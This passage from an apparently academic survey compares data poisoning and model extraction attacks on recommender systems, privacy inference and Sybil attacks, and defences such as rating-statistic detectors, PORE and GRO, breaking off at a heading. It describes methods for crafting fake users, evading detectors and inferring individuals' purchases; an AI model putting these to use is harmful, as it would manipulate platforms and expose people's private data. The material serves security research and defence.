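Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, argue that extraction is what makes other attacks practical. They call it "very strong and universal", because an attacker with a copy can plan almost any attack on it and then transfer the attack to the original. Applied to poisoning, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

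1. Strong poisoning requires a model on which to plan the fake users.
2. Platforms hide their models, and usually their users' histories too.
3. The attacker therefore has to obtain a model by copying the victim through its outputs.

There is good evidence that using a model to plan an attack can help, especially against sequential recommenders. When Zhao and colleagues tested DDSP on sports products, it reached 5.94% of SASRec's users, or about 2,100 people. The random and bandwagon attacks each reached 0.04%, compared with 0.03% before any attack. On toys, DDSP reached 4.66%, while neither simple attack reached more than 0.08%.

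The need for a model is less clear in other cases. When Fang and colleagues attacked matrix factorisation with fake users planned for a different algorithm, random fillers did about as well on the Amazon data. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020), which introduced CopyAttack, noted that many earlier methods relied on full knowledge of the victim and its data. CopyAttack instead copies the profiles of real people from another site, for example using eBay profiles to attack Amazon.

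Platforms plausibly hide their models, but access to users' histories varies. Zhang, Yin and colleagues point out that visitors to YouTube, TikTok or BBC News cannot see what other people have watched or read. They say that even on Amazon, someone who finds a customer's review cannot tell what else that customer bought. DDSP's attacker relies on the reviews and ratings that some customers publish. Mao and colleagues note that platforms such as Amazon and Steam have released some of their data. Such data may be old and cover only the most vocal customers, but they are enough to train a surrogate.

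Two studies suggest that an attacker may not need to copy the victim recommender. DDSP trained its surrogate on 10% of the real histories and never queried the recommender. Its fake users also worked against CL4SRec, which has a different design, reaching 4.07% of users on sports products and 4.32% on toys. Mao and colleagues also trained a surrogate on partial data. With fake users equal to only 0.05% of real ones, they achieved a top-20 hit ratio of 0.38% on Amazon books, compared with zero for the closest earlier attack.

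An attacker can also use the victim's outputs without making a copy, as AlignPoison does. Other methods combine these outputs with outside information. For example, KGAttack learns how items are related by using their public descriptions, and tests its fake users with spy accounts.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues object that these alternatives need outside data, repeated retraining of the victim, or both. The objection is fair for methods that learn by trial and error, but weaker for DDSP, which needs only one retraining, the same as poisoning planned on a copy. Extraction seems most useful to a poisoner when histories are private but the recommender answers many queries.

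Such an attacker may still need many queries to copy the recommender. To plan 60 fake users, Yue and colleagues copied each MovieLens recommender by submitting almost as many histories as there are real users. They argue that the queries look like ordinary behaviour and would be hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, give the risk of detection as a reason to avoid repeated queries.

### How accurate does the copy have to be?

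If poisoning depended heavily on extraction, a more accurate copy should produce a stronger attack. But when Yue and colleagues planned their fake histories on the victim itself, the results were comparable with those from the copy. They suggest that the method of generating histories, not the copy's similarity to the victim, limited the attack.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that a poisoner does not need a faithful copy. Poisoning had its largest effect on Beauty, even though the copies there agreed with their victims on only 29% to 43% of the top ten. Beauty may be easier to poison, so the result does not mean that poor copies are better, but it does show that the attack can work despite low agreement.

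One likely reason is that this attack can work with a less accurate copy. It picks one item at random from ten that are unlikely to lead to the target, and even a rough copy can probably find such items, since most of the catalogue qualifies. The pollution attack has to find the few items that will raise the target most in one person's list, and small errors in the copy's scores can make it choose the wrong ones.

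Poisoning also differs from pollution in timing, because it acts on the model the platform trains afterwards rather than the one the attacker copied. Even a perfect copy describes the model before that training. To predict the result, an attacker would want the training data and the learning algorithm, and a copy made from outputs does not directly supply either. Yue and colleagues' attack does not try to predict the effect of retraining.

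A more sophisticated attack might benefit more from an accurate copy. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* gives some evidence on this, although its attackers train their surrogates on the full interaction data instead of copying the victim. It ran five optimised attacks against LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, planning each one first on matrix factorisation and then on LightGCN itself. The attacks planned on matrix factorisation achieved between 64% and 96% of the increase in hit ratio achieved by those planned on LightGCN. When the attacks also used the paper's method for improving transfer, all five did better with matrix factorisation as the surrogate. The five tests are not independent, because they share a victim and dataset, but they give no sign that a closer match is essential.

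Recent work on extraction has done little to settle whether a more accurate copy makes later attacks more successful. LLM4MEA, by Zhao and colleagues, mentions such attacks as a reason to worry about copying but tests none with its more accurate copies. The 2026 framework links accuracy to success, but only for pollution. On MovieLens, its copy of BERT4Rec agreed with the victim on 63.1% of the top ten, compared with 58.1% for Yue and colleagues' method, and the better copy raised the attack's success rate by two percentage points.

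A proper test of how a copy's accuracy affects poisoning would change only that accuracy and keep the victim, data and attack the same. Yue and colleagues had already made copies with different query budgets, so they could have planned the same attack on each copy and retrained the victim each time.

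## How poisoning and extraction differ, and the cases in between

Yue and colleagues' two-stage attack copies a recommender and then poisons the original. The two stages affect the platform very differently, even when one attacker carries out both.

| | Data poisoning | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| What it violates | Integrity | Confidentiality |
| What the attacker does | Writes false behaviour into the system | Reads the system's recommendation lists |
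| When it takes effect | After the platform trains on the false data | Once the attacker has trained the copy |
| Access it needs | Accounts whose actions enter the training data | A way to submit many histories and see the results |
| Who suffers | Users, competing sellers and the platform | Mainly the platform |
| What trace it leaves | Fake accounts and their ratings or clicks | Queries, if the platform logs them |
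| Whether the platform can undo it | Partly, by deleting the accounts and retraining | No, though the copy may go out of date |

In computer security, a system keeps its integrity as long as nobody tampers with its data or behaviour, and its confidentiality as long as outsiders cannot learn what its owner keeps secret.

A poisoner usually has to wait for the platform to retrain its model, while someone copying the model does not. But false ratings can affect neighbourhood and random-walk systems as soon as they are recorded, because these systems compute recommendations directly from the recorded ratings.

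Poisoning harms other sellers, whose items lose the places in recommendation lists that the target item gains. Extraction doesn't change anyone's recommendations, but the platform loses exclusive use of a model it paid to develop. Users are harmed only if someone uses the copied model against them.

In a poisoning attack, the fake accounts have to stay in the data until the platform trains on it, which gives the platform time to find them. Deleting them later and retraining removes their direct influence, but real people may have clicked on or bought the promoted item in the meantime, and those actions stay in the data and can keep promoting it. After an extraction, there is nothing in the recommender to repair, and the platform cannot take the copy back. It can only retrain on newer data, which makes the copy less accurate as tastes and the catalogue change.

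Some attacks are harder to classify. Here, an attack counts as poisoning if it adds false data that change what the recommender learns, and as extraction if it uses the recommender's outputs to build a substitute model.

### A surrogate built from public ratings

Huang and colleagues attack NeuMF using a poison model trained on ratings, which an attacker could collect from public pages. The attacker never queries the target system for recommendations.

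This is poisoning without extraction, because the poison model learns only from the ratings. The attacker could build it without querying the recommender, so limits on queries would make no difference.

Resembling the victim does not by itself make a model stolen. Models trained on similar data can be very alike, and some of those that Zhu and colleagues trained without queries agreed with their victims on about 90% of a list. If resemblance were enough, two companies that trained the same published algorithm on the same public data would have stolen from each other. The poison model is also a poor copy by design. It imitates the victim as it would be after a successful attack, so it should rank the target item differently from the current victim.

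### Queries without a copy

AlignPoison, the attack on generative recommenders, queries the victim model. Zhang and colleagues keep only item counts and the trigger's ranks from the responses, then design the fake histories without further queries.

AlignPoison is also only a poisoning attack, though it breaches confidentiality a little because the attacker uses the platform's answers to estimate unpublished overall popularity figures. The attacker cannot use those estimates to predict what the recommender would suggest to a new customer, as they could with a copy of the recommender.

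Poisoning and extraction differ in the number of queries they use. On the MicroLens video data, a poisoning attack with a budget of 20 queries raised target hits by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for random prefixes, which need no queries. For extraction, Yue and colleagues used 5,000 whole histories to copy a recommender.

These numbers make the boundary between poisoning and extraction look sharper than it is. AlignPoison submits catalogue items one at a time and collects the resulting recommendation lists. If the attacker saved these lists, they would exactly match the recommender's answers to those one-item histories, but they would be useless for any other history and so a poor replacement for the recommender. Training a model on the saved lists to predict the missing answers would be extraction, even if the model predicted them badly.

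### Learning from the victim's reactions

PoisonRec, which learns by trial and error on the victim itself, alternates reading and writing throughout, so it has no separate copying stage.

The attack that Song and colleagues tested on eight recommendation algorithms is still only poisoning. In each case, the program learned a strategy for choosing fake actions. Because the strategy works, it must reflect something about the victim recommender, but it cannot produce a recommendation list for a given user.

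Extraction is easiest if the recommender stays the same until the attacker has finished copying it, but a poisoning attack such as PoisonRec needs the recommender to change, because the attack learns from the effects of its own injections.

### When a click is both a query and training data

A recommender's programming interface may accept any interaction history and return a list of recommendations without storing anything. On an ordinary website, the history is whatever the account has done, so the attacker has to click on an item to see what the recommender suggests next. The platform may record this query and later train on it.

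Such a click is an extraction query as soon as the recommender responds to it, and it also becomes poisoning if the platform later trains on it. The platform then has false data to remove, even if the attacker did not intend to poison the model.

The effect could be large. If an attacker used a new account for each of the 5,000 histories in Yue and colleagues' MovieLens-1M test, the attack size would be 83%, because the dataset has 6,040 genuine users. There would be about as many false interactions as genuine ones. On Steam, which has 334,542 users, the same 5,000 accounts would give an attack size of 1.5%.

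These histories would probably not promote any particular item. They follow the recommender's own suggestions, so training on them would tend to reinforce what it already recommends. That could still be a problem for the attacker, because the victim would be changing while it was being copied. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments. They describe retraining the victim on genuine data and the fake users' histories, and do not mention adding the earlier queries.

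An attacker could also deliberately use the same data for extraction and poisoning. Yue and colleagues admit that their fake histories, which alternate the target with other items, look easy to detect, and they suggest mixing in generated data that resembles real behaviour. The histories from the copying stage would be an obvious source. Yue and colleagues did not test this mixing, so it is unclear how much it would weaken the promotion of the target.

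### Reading about people instead of the model

The table pairs reading a recommender's outputs with model theft, but an attacker can also read them to learn about the recommender's users. Fang and colleagues treat such privacy attacks as separate from both poisoning and profile pollution.

*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that public lists such as "customers who bought this item also bought" can reveal what one person has bought. The attacker only needs to know some of the person's past choices, perhaps from public reviews, and to record how the lists change, without using fake accounts or a copy of the model.

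Suppose a reader has publicly reviewed three obscure books. If the reader buys a fourth, its measured similarity to all three increases. An attacker who sees the fourth book enter or climb the similar-items lists of all three at about the same time can infer that this reader probably bought it. In the simplest version, the attacker counts the lists in which an item has risen and infers a purchase when the count passes a threshold. Obscure books are the most informative, because one purchase hardly affects a bestseller's list.

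A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable inferences. On the book site LibraryThing, the researchers followed three very active users for four months, starting with 200 known books for each. They could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or six with 90% accuracy.

They could not check most of their inferences about Amazon customers, but a few customers later reviewed the inferred item. In one case, an old R&B album's sales rank improved from over 70,000 to under 15,000, and on the same day the album rose in the lists for three items a customer had reviewed. The customer reviewed the album within two months.

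For a larger test, Calandrino and colleagues built their own recommender from the Netflix ratings of 10,000 people. The attacker knew half of each person's history and targeted those with at least 100 known ratings. The attack recovered 4.5% of the ratings these people made in one month, with 90% accuracy. The researchers expected the attack to be much harder with all 460,000 users in the dataset, because many people would rate the same pair of films on the same day. The risk therefore seems greatest on small sites and for people with unusual tastes.

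Inferring a person's private data from a recommender's outputs is a breach of confidentiality but not extraction. The attacker learns the contents of the training data, and the person concerned suffers more than the platform does. The attack looks for the small change that one person causes in the outputs, which a copy of the recommender would tend to miss because it learns general patterns. On the recommendation site Hunch, the attack correctly inferred about 74% of simulated users' hidden answers to personal questions, compared with about 34% for a method that predicted the same answers from general patterns.

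Later work studies membership inference, which means determining whether a recommender was trained on a particular person's data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare recommender, where the answer might reveal details of someone's treatment. Many of these attacks first train a "shadow" recommender, similar to a poisoner's surrogate, and do much worse when the attacker knows neither the victim recommender's design nor what its data look like. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) avoids the need for a shadow recommender by checking whether a person's recommendations are closer to that person's past choices or to generally popular items. If they are closer to the past choices, the recommender was probably trained on them.

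### Fake users who read

Calandrino and colleagues also proposed an attack that uses fake accounts to spy on someone. In the toy bookshop, one of Eve's accounts copied Alice's ratings and became her nearest neighbour, so it could influence what she saw. Because similarity is mutual, Alice also becomes a close neighbour of the account, and the shop may recommend her other books to it.

If the recommender uses the k nearest neighbours, the attacker creates k accounts and gives each one the items they know the victim likes. Ideally, each account's neighbours are then the other k − 1 fake accounts and the victim. The fake accounts contain only items the attacker already knew about, so any new item recommended to them must come from the victim's history. Calandrino and colleagues estimated that about eight known items would be enough on a site with hundreds of thousands of users, but did not test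 the attack.

Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack*, tested a Sybil attack on MovieLens 100K with ten fake accounts per victim. Even when the attacker knew half of the victim's ratings, about 53 films for an average user, fewer than half of the guesses were right. Other real users kept displacing the victim from the fake accounts' neighbourhoods. All but 45 of the 943 users had a "perfectly similar" counterpart in the data.

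That number reflects the similarity formula more than people's tastes. The formula uses only films that both people have rated, so two people who share a single film always get a perfect score, even if one loved it and the other hated it. A later paper with the same main title, *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack: Similarity Metrics do Matter!*, found that the attack's effect varied greatly with the recommender's formula. Frey and colleagues' result therefore shows that eight items are not always enough, but not that the attack is generally weak.

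The attack uses poisoning methods to breach confidentiality. It could also damage the victim's recommendations, since the fake accounts may fill the victim's neighbourhood without contributing new items to recommend. The attacker gains nothing from this damage, and the victim might notice a sudden drop in recommendations.

One set of fake accounts could also serve both purposes. *Privacy-preserving and yet Robust Collaborative Filtering Recommender as a Service* (2019) warns that an attacker can use fake profiles to infer private information and to manipulate recommendations, and that encrypting users' data makes such profiles very hard to detect. It also describes a case much closer to extraction, in which a few colluding users recover a matrix factorisation system's item embeddings and use them to run their own recommendation service.

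### Poisoning that makes a model leak

In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues used poisoning to make trained models reveal more about other people's data. The attacker adds false examples once, before training, and then only queries the model.

The attacker tries to make the model's output depend on whether the original record was in the training data. Adding many copies of the record would not help, because the model would then memorize it either way. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the approach with a classifier that labels an image by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours in the training data.

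Suppose a model labels an image by majority vote among the three closest images in its data, and an attacker wants to know whether the data includes a certain photograph labelled "dog". The attacker adds two copies of the photograph, one labelled "dog" and one labelled "cat", and a nearly identical picture labelled "cat", then queries the model once with the photograph. If the original is in the data, the three closest images are the original and its two copies, and the model answers "dog" by two votes to one. If it is absent, the nearly identical picture takes its place and the model answers "cat".

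Poisoning also helped a great deal with neural networks, although they give less clear-cut answers. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attacker added eight false examples to find out whether a particular image was in the training data. The attack detected images that were present 59% of the time, up from 7% without poisoning. With or without poisoning, it wrongly reported absent images as present 0.1% of the time. Adding 64 false sentences to a language model's training data cut the typical number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

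*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) increased leakage in a similar way with little effect on the model's ordinary performance.

These attacks are poisoning because they corrupt the training data, but they harm confidentiality. They are not extraction, because the attacker learns about individual records and does not copy the model.

No one seems to have published a demonstration of this kind of poisoning on a trained recommender. Frey and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used a neighbourhood system. Its fake users also got close to one person instead of making the whole model leak more.

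The three-item random-walk catalogue suggests that the idea could carry over. User 1 has rated A, user 2 has rated A and B, every rating is 5, and the system recommends one new item. Suppose the attacker controls user 1 and wants to know whether user 2 has also rated T. Without a fake user, B and T would tie if user 2 had rated T, so the attacker might not be able to tell from the recommendation. The attacker therefore adds a fake user who gives A a 5 and T a 4.

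| Has user 2 rated T? | Score of B for user 1 | Score of T for user 1 | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.037 | 0.032 | B |
| Yes | 0.027 | 0.057 | T |

The fake user brings T just below B, so that user 2's rating decides which item the attacker sees. This works neatly because nobody else is using the system. On a real platform, other people's ratings would keep moving both items, and the attacker would have to separate their influence from user 2's.

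## Defences against each threat

The obvious defence against poisoning is to find and delete fake accounts before the platform next trains its model. A company can look at IP addresses, links between accounts and the way people click. Researchers using public datasets usually have only the ratings, so they look for rating patterns that genuine users rarely produce.

### Rating statistics

One common statistic, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), measures how far a user's ratings differ from each item's average. It gives more weight to items that few people have rated:

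RDMA = (1/n) · Σ |r(i) − r̄(i)| / o(i)

The sum runs over the n items the user has rated. Here r(i) is the user's rating of item i, r̄(i) is the item's average rating and o(i) is its number of ratings.

Suppose a target film has five genuine ratings averaging 3, and a fake user gives it a 5. The film now has six ratings averaging 3.33, so the fake rating deviates from the mean by 1.67 and contributes 1.67/6, or 0.278. The fake user also gives a 4 to a film with 100 ratings averaging 3.5, which adds 0.005, and a 3 to a film with 50 ratings averaging 4, which adds 0.02. The account's RDMA is 0.303/3, or about 0.10, and nearly all of it comes from the target film.

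If 47 fake users give the target a 5, its average rises to 4.81 over 52 ratings. The target's contribution to the account's RDMA falls to 0.004, and the RDMA itself falls to about 0.01. A large attack can therefore hide its accounts by pulling the average towards their ratings.

Another statistic, filler mean target difference (FMTD), is the difference between a user's average rating for the items they gave top marks and their average for everything else they rated. For this fake user it is 5 − 3.5, or 1.5, however many other fake users are in the attack. But many genuine users also give one film top marks and the rest middling ratings.

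### A nearest-neighbour detector

Fang and colleagues calculated five such statistics for each user and trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a user as genuine or fake according to the most similar users in its training set. The training set had 150 genuine users and 150 fake ones made with the attack under test. A real platform often would not have examples of the attack to train on.

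The detector still missed many fake users. On the Amazon video data, optimising the fillers did not make fake users harder to detect. At an attack size of 5%, the detector missed 50% of fake users with optimised fillers and 51% of those with random fillers. At 1%, it missed 22% and 28% respectively. On MovieLens, optimising the fillers did make fake users harder to detect at an attack size of 1%, where the detector missed 39% of those with optimised fillers and 24% of those with random fillers. At 5%, the two rates were almost equal.

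Fang and colleagues suggest that larger attacks are harder to detect because their accounts are more varied. The shift in the target's average may be another reason.

The detector also flagged about 7% of genuine Amazon users. With 5% fake users, it caught 127 of 254 fake accounts but removed roughly 370 real people. With 1% fake users, it caught 40 of 51 fake accounts and removed about as many real people. Fang and colleagues propose showing bestsellers to the people the detector wrongly excludes.

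The table shows hit ratios for random targets before and after the platform removed every flagged account. The ratios after removal cover only the genuine users who remained.

| Data and attack size | Random attack | Random, after removal | Optimised attack | Optimised, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1% | 0.0030 | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.0024 |
| MovieLens, 5% | 0.0052 | 0.0031 | 0.0168 | 0.0109 |
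| Amazon, 1% | 0.0377 | 0.0087 | 0.0625 | 0.0197 |
| Amazon, 5% | 0.2692 | 0.1530 | 0.2966 | 0.1788 |

Removing accounts had roughly the same effect as making the attack smaller. After losing half its accounts, the 5% attack on Amazon did about as well as a 3% attack with no detector, which reached 0.1828. An attacker who registers twice as many accounts could probably make up the loss.

### A detector that looks for the target

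Huang and colleagues used a two-phase detector on MovieLens 100K. First, a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, uses the same five statistics to flag suspicious users. The detector then counts how many of these users gave each film the highest rating. It treats any film with more than four such ratings as a target, deletes the suspicious users who gave a target the highest rating, and clears the rest.

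These are the results for random targets with 5% fake users. Without an attack or a detector, the hit ratio was 0.0025.

| Attack | Fake users missed | Genuine users removed | Hit ratio, no detector | Hit ratio, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0078 | 0.0020 |
| Bandwagon | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.0081 | 0.0019 |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.0090 | 0.0031 |
| Poison model | 23.4% | 12.9% | 0.0151 | 0.0067 |

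Across all attack sizes, the detector missed between 23% and 38% of the poison model's fake accounts and less than 6% of those from the other attacks. Even so, it cut the poison model's reach from about 14 people to six. With 1% fake users, all four attacks had the same hit ratio, 0.0029, so the poison model no longer had an advantage.

The attack's fake accounts are harder to detect, probably because it picks films with high predicted scores, which tend to be widely rated. Randomly chosen filler films are mostly obscure, and the same rating deviation on an obscure film adds much more to a user's RDMA.

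Counting top ratings did little to clear genuine users in this case. The support vector machine had wrongly flagged 14.1% of them, or about 133 people. In a group that large, many popular films will have more than four top ratings, so the detector treats those films as targets and removes the users who gave the ratings. Counting can also miss fake users. With only five fake accounts, some targets stayed below the threshold, and the detector removed none of their fake users.

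The two papers report very different detection results for the random attack. At an attack size of 5% on MovieLens 100K, Fang and colleagues' detector missed 41% of the fake accounts and Huang and colleagues' missed 0.2%. The fake users had ten fillers in one paper and 30 in the other, and the classifiers were different. Huang and colleagues also put the statistics on a common scale, which they say helped a great deal. Fang and colleagues do not mention doing so. Without a common scale, the statistic with the largest values has the most influence on a nearest-neighbour classifier. How hard an attack is to detect may therefore depend as much on the detector as on the attack.

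### When there are no ratings to check

These statistics only work on ratings. In click data, every recorded value is 1, so no user deviates from an item's average and the statistics are zero for everyone. Huang and colleagues therefore did not test their detector on the Last.fm data.

Zhang and colleagues tested Fraudulent Action Propagation, a detector from 2015, on the fake histories that AlignPoison adds to a generative recommender's training data. When set to flag 1% of genuine users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, depending on the dataset and attack size, which is no better than flagging accounts at random. A second detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the recommender's internal representations, also separated AlignPoison's histories from real ones less well than it separated those of the bandwagon attack.

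AlignPoison may still be detectable. All the fake histories for a given target end with the same trigger followed by that target, so a platform could count such endings and look for sudden increases, much as Huang and colleagues' detector counts top ratings. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and leave a systematic study of defences to others.

Counting works less well against small attacks. On MovieLens-1M, Huang and colleagues' threshold of about 0.4% of genuine users would be 24 accounts, but the smallest attack Mao and colleagues tested, at 0.05%, would use only three.

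### Training a recommender to resist

*Improving the Shortest Plank*, a 2024 paper on robust training, divides the main defences into detection and adversarial training, in which a platform prepares its model for interference. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) describes the usual approach as disturbing the model's own parameters during training. In its general form, this means solving

minimise over w: L(w) + λ · max L(w + Δ), subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

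where w is the set of embeddings and weights, L is the ordinary training loss and Δ is the small change that does the most harm. SharpAP, the method that makes attacks transfer better, uses the same kind of worst-case calculation for the opposite purpose. The defender wants recommendations that stay good when the model shifts a little, and the attacker wants fake users that keep working.

A disturbance of length 0.1 hardly affects a user whose embedding has length 2 but is large for one whose embedding has length 0.5. PamaCF, the method from *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024), therefore scales the disturbance to each user's embedding. Another method, APT, has the defender add fake users designed to make the model more robust.

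*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested both methods and a principal component analysis (PCA) detector on MovieLens-1M. The table shows top-10 hit ratios with 1% fake users.

| Victim and attack | No defence | PCA detector | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, RevAdv | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| LightGCN, RevAdv | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
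| LightGCN, RevAdv with SharpAP | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

No defence in the full comparison, which includes two other attacks, cut a hit ratio by more than about a fifth. Even a perfect defence would not have cut the ratios to zero, because the targets already appeared on some lists before the attack. On top-20 lists, LightGCN's hit ratio with no attack was 85% of its ratio under RevAdv, so a perfect defence would have cut it by only 15%. PamaCF's 10% cut on top-10 lists may therefore have undone more than half of RevAdv's effect and about half of SharpAP's. These are rough estimates because the comparison leaves out the top-10 ratios without an attack.

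The PCA detector cut the hit ratio by 7% for SharpAP and by only 1% for RevAdv, which does not support the paper's claim that SharpAP's fake users are harder to spot. The paper bases this claim on a map of LightGCN's embeddings, where SharpAP's fake users mix with genuine users while RevAdv's form tight clusters.

A platform can also give its model data besides interactions. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) mentions adding item attributes, text and images. This should reduce the effect of fake clicks, but sellers often write the text, and attacks such as TextSimu work by editing it.

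### A guarantee against a limited number of fake users

Attackers can adapt to any of these defences once they know about them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, tried to end this contest with a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any recommendation algorithm:

1. Pick a random group of s users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Have it name one item for each user in the group.
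3. Repeat this many times, by default 100,000.
4. Recommend to each user the ten items with the most votes.

A small group may contain no fake users, and then the attacker has no influence on its vote. Jia and colleagues call a system (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r items on that user's list come from a chosen set whenever there are at most e fake users. The chosen set can be the list the user would have seen without an attack, or the items the user later liked. In the second case, an r of 3 on a ten-item list guarantees a precision of at least 0.3. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system and each fake user rates every item in the catalogue.

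The size of the guarantee depends on how many groups are clean, meaning they contain no fake users. On MovieLens 100K, the default group has 200 of the 943 users. With nine fake users in the data, only 12% of the groups that include a given person are clean. In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes of the other 88%. To push a good item off a ten-item list, the attacker needs ten other items to beat it, and can give each of them 8.8% of the votes. The good item is safe only if it gets more than that, so about 74% of the clean groups must vote for it.

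With 11 fake users, the clean groups have 7.5% of the votes, while the attacker can give ten items more than 9% each, so PORE cannot guarantee any item to any user. At the default settings, its guarantee therefore covers at most ten fake users, an attack size of about 1.1%. Smaller groups would extend the guarantee to more fake users, but each recommender would have less training data.

PORE loses little accuracy. With an item-based algorithm, precision on ten-item lists went from 0.331 to 0.333 on MovieLens 100K and from 0.270 to 0.263 on MovieLens-1M. With BPR, it rose slightly on the smaller dataset and from 0.324 to 0.363 on the larger one. These tests used groups of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the defaults of 200 and 500. With groups of 300, the guarantee on MovieLens 100K would disappear at six fake users. Jia and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack hardly changed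 with group size, so the difference from the defaults may not matter much. The larger drawback is the amount of computing PORE needs, and for MovieLens-10M they trained 1,000 recommenders instead of 100,000.

More seriously, PORE protects the quality of a list but does not keep a promoted item off it. Even if nine of ten items are safe, a promoter can still take the tenth place. At the default settings, PORE cannot rule out promotion by even a single fake user. That user appears in about 21% of the groups that include a given person, so the target could get 21% of the votes. Each group has one vote, so the tenth item on a list can never have more than 10%. The target might get far fewer votes in practice, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Jia and colleagues leave a limit on how many people could see a promoted item to future work.

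They also suggest that a stronger guarantee might be possible if each fake user could rate only a few items. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) limits each fake user to ten ratings on MovieLens 100K and compares its guarantees with PORE's. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, since PORE allows for fake users who rate everything.

### Making a recommender harder to copy

Deleting fake users does not undo the extraction of a model, so a platform has to act while the attacker is still querying it. The simplest measure is to limit the number of queries. Yue and colleagues needed about a million recommendation lists to copy MovieLens recommenders. If each account could request 100 lists a day, collecting that many would take 100 accounts more than three months.

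Shorter recommendation lists also make model extraction harder. In Yue and colleagues' training method, the attacker's copy of the model learns from comparisons between neighbouring items in a list and between listed and unlisted items. A 100-item list provides 99 comparisons of the first kind and 100 of the second, while a ten-item list provides 9 and 10. The attacker would need about ten times as many ten-item lists to get the same number of comparisons, though some comparisons are more useful than others.

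Platforms could also look for unusual queries. Defences for image classifiers do this by checking whether an input resembles the data the model normally receives. Zhang, Yin and colleagues consider this much harder for recommenders, because real people behave so irregularly that an abnormal history is hard to define. Attackers can also change their query pattern to avoid detection.

Screening might still make copies worse. LLM4MEA, for example, relies on random choices to cover the catalogue, and those are the most likely to look strange.

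To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give distinctive answers to certain queries. A copy will tend to give the same answers, which may help the owner prove a theft but does not prevent one.

### Gradient-based Ranking Optimization

Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), the first defence designed specifically against copying a recommender. It trains the recommender to produce lists that are still useful to customers but mislead anyone who trains a copy on them.

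The platform cannot see the attacker's copy, so it trains a stand-in, called the student, on its own lists. It then works out which lists would maximise the student's loss. A list is hard to improve in small steps because an item is either in a given place or not. GRO therefore represents the list as a swap matrix, with a row for each place, a column for each item in the catalogue, and a 1 wherever an item occupies a place. Multiplying this matrix by the student's scores puts them in the order of the recommender's list. The student's loss then has a gradient for every entry in the matrix, which shows how the loss would respond to putting a different item in each place.

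Take a catalogue of four items and a list of two. The recommender returns C, then A. The student scores A at 1.0, B at 0.4, C at 1.2 and D at 0.1. If the loss looks only at order and requires a lead of 0.5, it is

max(0, 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5) = 0.3

Based on the gradients, the preferred list has D, the student's lowest-scored item, first and C, its highest-scored item, second. That list would raise the loss to 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6.

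A shop that showed everyone D first would soon lose its customers. The gradients may also favour one item for several places at once, which no real list can allow. GRO therefore only nudges the recommender in that direction, with a swap loss:

L_swap = (1/k) · Σ max(0, s(a_i) − s(b_i) + m)

Here a_i is the item currently in place i, b_i is the item that would harm the student most there, s is the recommender's score and m is a margin. The loss falls as b_i's score rises relative to a_i's. The platform trains by minimising the sum of the recommender's ordinary loss, the student's loss and λ · L_swap, then discards the student.

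Zhang, Yin and colleagues applied GRO to BERT4Rec and then copied the protected model with Yue and colleagues' attack, using 3,000 generated histories and lists of 100 items. They compared GRO with shuffling the list and with reversing it. On MovieLens-1M and MovieLens-20M, GRO preserved the recommender's accuracy best and produced the least accurate copy. On Steam, GRO reduced the recommender's accuracy slightly more than the other two defences did, but it made the copy much less accurate. Shuffling and reversing failed on that dataset, producing copies about as accurate as the original or better.

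GRO also worked when the attacker built the copy with NARM instead of BERT4Rec. On MovieLens-1M, reversing the list protected against copying about as well as GRO when the attacker had 1,000 histories, but much less well with 5,000. An attacker who guessed that the list was reversed could also restore the original order.

GRO's student learns with the same loss as the tested attack, so the defence is built around how that attacker uses the lists. A more determined attacker who ignored the order of items in the lists, or used one of the newer losses, might be harder to mislead. GRO also cannot affect what an attacker learns from other sources, such as real interaction data. The best λ was 1 on MovieLens-20M and 0.001 on Steam, so a platform would have to tune it by staging attacks on itself.

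### The defender as poisoner

A thief trains the copy on the victim's lists, so a defender who distorts those lists is poisoning the thief's training data. The mathematics is also similar. If w is the recommender's parameters and v the copy's, Zhang, Yin and colleagues want to

minimise over w: L_rec(w) − L_copy(w, v*)

subject to: v* is the v that minimises L_copy(w, v)

This is a bilevel problem like the one poisoners face. The student corresponds to the poisoner's surrogate, and the defence depends on transfer, as the poisoning attack does.

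The defender has a large advantage over an ordinary poisoner, who controls perhaps 1% of the users, because every list the thief collects comes from the altered recommender. Voting among many copies, as in PORE, would not help the thief, because the data has no clean majority. But the defender must show the same lists to genuine customers, so it can distort them only so far. GRO also has a different aim from ordinary poisoning, since it tries to make the copy generally bad rather than to promote anything.

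### Measures that help against both

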